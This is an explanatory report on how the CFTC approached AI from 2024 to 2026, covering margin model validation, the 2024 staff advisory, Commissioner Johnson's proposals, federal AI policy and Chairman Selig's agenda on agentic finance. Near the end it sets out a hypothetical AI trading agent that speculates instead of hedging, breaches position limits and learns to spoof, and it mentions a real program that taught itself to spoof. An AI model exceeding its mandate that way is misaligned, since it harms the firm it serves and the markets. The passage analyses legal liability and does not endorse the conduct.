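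The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Calculation of initial margin* requires the dealer to get written approval from the CFTC or a registered futures association before using its model to calculate initial margin. Without approval, the dealer must use a standard table, which sets initial margin for a commodity swap, for example, at 15% of the notional amount (the sum on which the parties base their payments). An approved model must estimate the loss that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded over ten business days, or over the life of the swap if that is shorter. Its data must cover between one and five years and include a period of significant financial stress, so the vendor's data from calm years would not be enough.

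The dealer's own risk unit must validate the model before use and on an ongoing basis by examining whether its design is sound, comparing its results with other sources and testing it against past data. Someone independent of the people who develop and operate the model must either perform the validation or review it. The regulation makes no exception for a model that the dealer bought.

On Tuesday the dealer misses a deadline. eCFR's *Collection and posting of initial margin*, the online text of the rule that staff cited in the advisory, requires it to collect at least the calculated amount by the business day after the trade. The dealer is $6 million short, far more than the $500,000 below which the parties need not transfer anything (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The rule excuses a dealer if the other party refuses or fails to pay and the dealer makes proper efforts to collect or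 begins to terminate the swap, but that exception doesn't apply here because the fund paid everything it was asked for.

The dealer could argue that it collected the amount an approved model had calculated, and that the regulation deals with faulty models separately. When validation reveals a material problem, the dealer must promptly tell the CFTC and the futures association, explain its response, and adjust the model to produce a suitably conservative figure. The dealer's argument is a reasonable one for a lighter penalty, but it is probably not a defence. The dealer must show on an ongoing basis that its model meets all the requirements, and this model never met them.

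Under eCFR's *Risk Management Program for swap dealers and major swap participants*, a swap dealer's governing body must approve its risk management programme in writing. The dealer's risk unit must be independent of its traders and report directly to senior management. The dealer must also have safeguards to detect and promptly correct deficiencies in its systems, and review and test the whole programme at least once a year.

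The dealer has to answer to the CFTC for the vendor's error, because these rules put duties on the dealer and none on the vendor. Suppose the fund defaults and the swaps cost the dealer $49 million. Full margin would have covered this, but the dealer holds only $44 million and loses $5 million. Whether it can recover the money from the vendor would depend largely on their contract. In January, Johnson quoted IOSCO's advice that firms put performance indicators and remedies for poor performance into such contracts.

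CFTC staff wrote two sentences about margin in the advisory, citing the rule on collecting it but not the rules on approving models or managing a dealer's risks. They left firms to decide what information to demand from a vendor, who should approve the purchase of a model and how well that person must understand it.

Still, the example supports technology-neutral rules. The margin regulation dates from 2016 and never mentions AI, but it is prescriptive enough that it already requires much of what Johnson wanted, including testing, data controls, documentation and a yearly audit report to senior management. It also restricts AI in a way its drafters may not have had in mind. A dealer must give 60 days' notice before any change to its model that would materially alter its margin requirements, so it could hardly use a model that updates itself every night unless the updates were trivial. Staff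 cited nothing as detailed for a chatbot or for a program that drafts disclosure documents, so a reminder of existing duties helps a firm much less with those uses.

### How lawyers received the advisory

Many of the law firms that wrote about the advisory summarised it for their clients, and some were unimpressed. A note for fund managers on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' articles, described it as an effort to keep up momentum and predicted that readers who had hoped for extensive guidance would find it "underwhelming". Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Advisory Cautions Firms to Remain Compliant When Deploying AI* judged that it "breaks little new ground". Moore & Van Allen's *CFTC Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that in January Johnson had raised the possibility of rulemaking, which may explain why some readers had expected more.

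The obvious reply is that staff meant the advisory as a reminder. They said so in its first paragraph, and Behnam described it as a way to engage with the market and keep firms compliant. The JD Supra note itself made a version of this reply. It was written shortly before a change of administration and a few months after the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The note suggested that, in those circumstances, the regulators were keeping up with the technology while preserving their flexibility.

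That is a fair answer to the complaint that the advisory contains nothing new, but a less convincing one to the complaint that it is unhelpful. A reminder can be specific, and staff had nearly a year of comments and committee work to draw on.

Lawyers filled some of the gaps. Histed and colleagues suggested that firms record each use of AI, the risk assessment they made and how they changed their policies as a result, and that they do a new assessment whenever they materially update a tool. Marc Gilman, a lawyer at the compliance-software company Theta Lake, went further in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets*. He wanted compliance teams to help write plain explanations of how each AI application works, and to examine systems from training through monitoring after launch.

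This advice is sensible and close to what Johnson had asked for, but much of it is the lawyers' own. Staff had written that they expect firms to assess the risks of AI, but the JD Supra note quoted them as writing that firms "will [need to] assess" those risks. A client who read only the note could easily mistake an expectation for a new requirement.

### Johnson's plan to find out how firms use AI

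Johnson thought the CFTC knew too little about how firms were using AI. The request for comment could not fully solve this, because few firms had answered it. She proposed two ways to get information directly from firms.

Johnson's simpler proposal, which she made in March and April 2024, was to expand the CFTC's annual systems examination questionnaire to include questions about firms' adoption of AI and the associated risks. This would let examiners hear from firms that did not want to write a public letter.

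The other was a survey. On 9 April 2024 the Market Risk Advisory Committee approved a working plan under which its Future of Finance subcommittee would examine whether the CFTC should survey registrants. The survey would ask how firms were using different types of AI, what risks they saw and how they were reducing them. The CFTC might make it part of its examinations. The subcommittee might also recommend new guidance, advisories or rules if it found gaps in the existing ones. Possible subjects included testing, data controls, bias, privacy and the consistency of model output. The December advisory has little or nothing on several of these subjects, so the survey could have supplied the evidence for a more demanding document.

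The plan was modest, however. The committee had agreed to study the possibility of a survey, which is some way from sending one out.

Not much seems to have come of either idea. In the advisory, staff wrote only that they "may" discuss AI during routine oversight such as examinations, and encouraged firms to talk to them about new risks. On the same day, Johnson was still calling for "enhanced information gathering" and for more resources so that several CFTC divisions could supervise more complex technology. She reviewed the agency's work on AI at George Washington University in the summer of 2025, and mentioned the request for comment and the advisory but no survey of firms. She took a list of common uses of AI in finance from a May 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. That report covers financial services in general, so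 it is a poor substitute for a survey of the derivatives markets. Johnson gave no sign that the CFTC had asked firms about AI in examinations, though it may have done so without publishing the results.

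## How the approach fitted federal AI policy, and what followed

### What President Biden asked of the CFTC

Johnson had already set out many of her views on AI in the Cohen Lecture when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the order gave her another argument for acting on them. Johnson (2024) quoted the order's passage on independent regulators in *Speech of Commissioner Kristin Johnson*, her February address to the New York City Bar Association. Independent regulators are agencies, such as the CFTC, whose leaders the President appoints but whose decisions he has traditionally not directed.

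Biden encouraged independent regulatory agencies to consider using their "full range of authorities" to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy, and to address other risks from AI, including risks to financial stability. They could make rules or clarify where existing rules and guidance already applied to AI. For example, they might clarify a firm's responsibility to check and monitor the AI services it buys. They might also clarify how transparent AI models should be and how well firms should be able to explain their use of them.

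The passage on independent regulators in Biden's order set no task or deadline, so the CFTC could have considered the matter and done nothing without breaking any legal duty. Other parts of the order gave instructions. For example, the Treasury Secretary had 150 days to publish a report on how financial firms could manage the cybersecurity risks of AI, and the Treasury published it in March 2024.

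Johnson did not always keep to this distinction. In April 2024 she spoke of bringing the CFTC "into compliance" with the order, but an agency cannot violate a suggestion that it consider something. She was more accurate in February, when she used "encouraging", and in May, when she said in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (Johnson, 2024) that one of her proposals was consistent with the administration's "expectations". She may have meant no more than that in April. Still, "compliance" makes new AI policy sound obligatory, when the Commission was free to choose and its power to act came from the Commodity Exchange Act.

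Both CFTC documents fit what Biden had suggested in his executive order. For the request, staff took their definition of AI from the order, which had taken it from a statute. In the advisory, they clarified where existing rules apply, but they only partly followed his suggestion about outside suppliers and did not take up the one about explaining models. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the order shaped the advisory, because a reminder of existing rules is also the easiest thing for staff to issue without a vote by the commissioners.

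### The Blueprint, the NIST framework and the Treasury's request

Johnson also drew on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in October 2022. It created no legal rights. It set out five principles for automated systems: they should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, they should protect people's data, people should receive notice and an explanation, and people should be able to opt out and reach a human who can fix problems. Johnson's principle of "notice and explainability" is close to the fourth of these. The opt-out makes sense for someone whose loan application a computer has rejected, but it is harder to apply to derivatives markets, because a trader can't realistically ask for a human to match orders on an electronic exchange.

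In January, CFTC staff had asked about the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That framework was more useful to a financial regulator because it is a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. Late in 2023, the Biden administration had announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST to turn the framework into guidelines, tests and benchmarks. In February 2024, NIST added a consortium of hundreds of organisations to help. Johnson wanted financial regulators to take part in this work.

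The Treasury issued its own request for information on 6 June 2024, about the uses, opportunities and risks of AI across financial services. Johnson later wrote that she had represented the CFTC in developing it. The CFTC's request had similar aims, but the two led to different documents in December 2024. The Treasury published a report on how financial firms were using AI, for example to detect anomalies, verify customers' identities and draft reports for regulators, while CFTC staff issued a reminder of existing duties. The Treasury's report was closer to what Johnson had wanted from a survey of firms.

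### A task force of eight regulators

In the February speech, Johnson proposed joining this federal work through an inter-agency task force. It would have had eight members. The CFTC and the SEC regulate markets. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervise banks, and the National Credit Union Administration supervises credit unions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau protects borrowers and other customers, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

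The task force would have helped the AI Safety Institute develop guidelines, benchmarks and best practices for finance. It would also have made recommendations to the institute and evaluated its proposals. In May, Johnson said the CFTC should take the lead in creating the task force, mainly because many firms run several businesses or belong to large banking groups and so answer to several regulators. An AI system may cause trouble in more than one of those businesses, she argued, and the regulators may write conflicting rules for it.

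A banking group might use one chatbot for customers who trade shares, trade futures or want a mortgage. Under the SEC's 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest, the group would have had to review its use of the chatbot with the share traders. The CFTC had proposed nothing comparable for the futures traders. Some firms appear to have worried about such differences. Johnson (2025), in *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at GAIM Ops AI Summit*, quoted the Treasury's March 2024 report, in which some financial institutions expressed concern that state, federal and foreign regulators would each take a different approach.

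An obvious weakness of the proposal is that Johnson did not explain why the Financial Stability Oversight Council could not set up a working group on AI. All eight agencies already belong to the council, and she cited a Treasury partnership involving its members as a good example of coordination. One possible answer is that the council deals mainly with threats to the whole financial system, whereas her task force would have written technical guidance. That guidance could have supplied the AI standards that CFTC staff left unnamed in the advisory. But neither the council nor the task force could have made the agencies adopt the same rules.

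The task force does not seem to have been created. *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson On Her Departure* (Johnson, 2025), published on 21 May, still presents it as something she had asked for. She noted that the CFTC had named its first chief AI officer shortly after she announced the proposal, but one appointment at one agency did little to create an eight-member body. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, the partner she had chosen, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Johnson nevertheless continued to call for regulators to work together on AI standards that summer.

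### The order goes and the advisory stays

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a review of what agencies had done under it, so that they could suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered his own AI policy. In February he ordered independent agencies, which Biden had only encouraged to act, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review.

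The revocation had little direct effect on the CFTC's documents. The comment period had closed nine months earlier, and the definition of AI remains in the statute. Staff had based the advisory on the Commodity Exchange Act and the agency's own rules, which Trump had not changed.

Johnson was at Davos on the day of the revocation. Her remarks at the Global Blockchain Business Council's annual meeting (Johnson, 2025) mentioned the change of leadership in Washington but not the order. She repeated her requests for the inter-agency task force, an AI task force in the Division of Enforcement and more money for supervision. She also gave a new argument for the inter-agency task force, that coordination would bring efficiency and clarity to firms dealing with "diverse and sometimes divergent" rules. This argument was probably more persuasive to the new administration than an appeal to Biden's order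 would have been.

The AI advisory was more vulnerable to a change in the CFTC's own leadership. On 28 March 2025, under acting chair Caroline Pham, CFTC staff withdrew two advisories on cryptocurrency derivatives by publishing a letter for each. According to CoinDesk's *U.S CFTC Withdraws 2 Crypto Staff Advisories Citing ‘Market Growth and Maturity’*, the older one, from 2018, advised exchanges on listing such products, including a suggested reporting threshold of five bitcoins for large traders. Staff wrote that the market had grown and that they now had enough experience to do without that advisory.

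The other withdrawal is a closer precedent. In May 2023 staff reminded clearinghouses to comply with existing rules when clearing digital assets, which might carry greater cyber and operational risks. Staff later withdrew that advisory to avoid suggesting that the agency treated digital-asset derivatives differently from other products. They could use nearly the same wording to withdraw the AI advisory, which also reminds firms of existing duties for one new technology. An agency that considers itself technology-neutral can always argue that it doesn't need a special document on AI.

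Staff do not appear to have withdrawn Letter 24-17. Johnson cited it as current on 7 April 2025, ten days after staff withdrew guidance on crypto, and she was still discussing it that summer. In April, however, she said that regulated firms "must" assess the risks of AI and update their controls. Staff had written only that they expected firms to do so. If staff withdrew the letter, firms would have the same legal duties but would lose a convenient list of them and some indication of what examiners might ask.

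Acting chair Pham's changes also made Johnson's proposal for an AI fraud task force less likely to succeed, because Johnson was asking for a new specialised team while Pham was closing them. CoinDesk reported that the agency had cut its many specialised enforcement teams to two in the name of efficiency.

### Johnson's last months in office

Johnson's term expired in April 2025, but she stayed until September. In her May statement on her departure, she wrote that regulators were "still in a learning phase" about AI. She had spent more than a year proposing policy on AI, though most of her proposals were for ways to learn more about it.

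In her last months as a commissioner, Johnson turned to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks and adjust their plans with little human supervision. In a keynote at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas on 29 May (Johnson, 2025), she used a drive across New York to compare it with generative AI. A model that only generates text may give excellent directions until a street closes, while an agent should notice the closure and find another route. In finance, agents might review transactions, monitor a borrower's credit continuously or intervene in suspicious payments.

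The same independence worried her, because an agent that takes in false data and then acts on its own output can make its errors worse without anyone noticing. She listed other risks, including hijacking, the lack of a human in the loop and accountability, but did not say who should be accountable.

She had a more developed plan for outside suppliers. In December 2024 her Market Risk Advisory Committee had recommended that clearinghouses run a programme requiring them to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan how to replace it. The committee also drafted language for the rule. This technology-neutral approach could address many of the problems of bought-in AI, and it was much closer to a workable regulation than her six principles of February 2024. The CFTC had separately proposed a resilience rule for futures brokers and swap dealers in December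 2023, and *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Johnson* still described it as a proposal in the summer of 2025.

That statement summarises two meetings in London on 14 July, one of them for regulators from the United States, Britain and Europe. Participants at the regulators' meeting wanted firms to keep monitoring AI after deploying it and to test it against imagined scenarios. At the other meeting, which included companies, participants thought humans should stay involved when AI raises alerts about possible misconduct. Some warned against leaving supervision to private vendors. The participants spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed, so it is impossible to tell which agencies held these views.

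In a speech at George Washington University that summer, Johnson described a South African company that had falsely claimed to trade bitcoin with its own AI program. She said the CFTC had won a $1.7 billion penalty, its largest ever, and presented the case as proof that existing, technology-neutral law could deal with misconduct involving AI. Later in the speech, she again asked for heavier penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud. The case was an awkward example for that proposal, because the CFTC had won its largest penalty without such a policy.

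### The CFTC under Michael Selig

Johnson's departure left Pham as the only commissioner, and Michael Selig succeeded Pham as head of the agency in December 2025. He presented his agenda to the futures industry in March 2026 in *The Next Era Of American Markets Leadership* (Selig, 2026). A summary by the law firm Willkie, *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026), highlighted principles-based regulation, harmonisation with the SEC, digital assets and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events such as elections. AI was not one of the summary's headline themes. Johnson could still have agreed with the emphasis on principles, and harmonisation with the SEC would achieve a small part of what she wanted from her task force.

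AI became more prominent later in the year. The agency's new Innovation Advisory Committee held its first meeting on 20 August, and Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) listed AI, crypto assets and prediction markets among its subjects. On 21 September the CFTC (2026) announced that its Innovation Task Force would hold a series of public roundtables called the Frontier Forum, starting with AI and "agentic finance".

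The Innovation Task Force differs from both task forces Johnson had proposed, since it neither brings together eight regulators nor prosecutes fraud. But with the roundtables, Selig is carrying out part of another of her proposals, whether or not he had it in mind. In May 2024 Johnson recommended "deep-dive" roundtables on AI, modelled on those the CFTC and SEC held jointly after the 2008 crisis while working out how to move swaps into clearinghouses. She wanted academics and public-interest groups to take part as well as firms. Selig similarly said the CFTC must talk to the people "building, using, and studying" new technology.

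Selig has also indicated that rules may follow. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports, less definitely than its headline, that the CFTC "may" write rules as AI moves into riskier uses such as trading and financial advice. Firms had already approached the agency about building AI models into advisory software and exchange functions. Selig expected many new tools that would let people develop trading strategies and get advice by chatting to a computer, and he wanted guardrails that would not stifle innovation. On this point Selig, Trump's chairman, has gone a little further than Biden's chairman, Behnam, who said in 2024 only that staff would watch for risks that might warrant new policy.

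The first forum took place on 28 October. Its agenda included a session on whether and how CFTC rules apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Selig promised what Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* called a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views. He also asked who is liable when an agent goes rogue.

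Existing law answers his question in some cases and not in others. Suppose a haulage company tells an AI agent to hedge its diesel costs, and the agent begins to speculate in fuel futures instead:

- **It buys more contracts than the CFTC's position limits allow.** The company is liable, because a trader can break these limits without meaning to.
- **It learns to spoof.** The company may escape liability for lack of intent, like the trading firm whose program taught itself to spoof. The Commodity Exchange Act does make a company answerable for an agent acting within the scope of its job, but Congress wrote that provision with people in mind. Even if a court applied it to software, it would still have to decide whether software can intend anything.
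- **It follows bad advice from its developer's model.** A developer that sells trading advice may have to register with the CFTC as an adviser. If it sells only general-purpose software, it probably falls outside the agency's rules, and the haulage company would have to rely on its contract.

The 2024 advisory helps with only some of this. Staff wrote it for regulated firms, so it is not addressed to the haulage company, which is an ordinary customer. A futures broker that carries the company's trades still has to supervise its own business. Agents that trade directly for such customers were a smaller concern in 2024, when staff were thinking mostly about firms using AI in their own operations.

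Selig's method otherwise resembles that of 2024. He has asked for comments, consulted a committee and left open the possibility of rules. He has also taken an interest in contracts tied to AI. He argued at the forum that businesses will need ways to hedge the cost of computing power, much as airlines hedge the price of fuel, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC’s Selig Sees Role for Compute Futures, Rules for AI Trading Agents* (2026). The CFTC would then regulate contracts whose prices depend on demand for AI, as well as the AI that trades them.

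Selig differs more clearly from Johnson on resources. She wanted the CFTC to use AI to detect fraud and manipulation, and to have more money and staff to supervise firms that use it. Bankless' *CFTC's Selig Credits AI Efficiency Amid Staffing Crunch* reports that Selig told a House committee AI is helping to fill a growing staffing gap. By October he was describing the agency's work on its own AI tools, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Such tools may well find suspicious trades faster than people can, but it is less clear that they could replace the examiners who would have to ask a firm why its AI agent made those trades.
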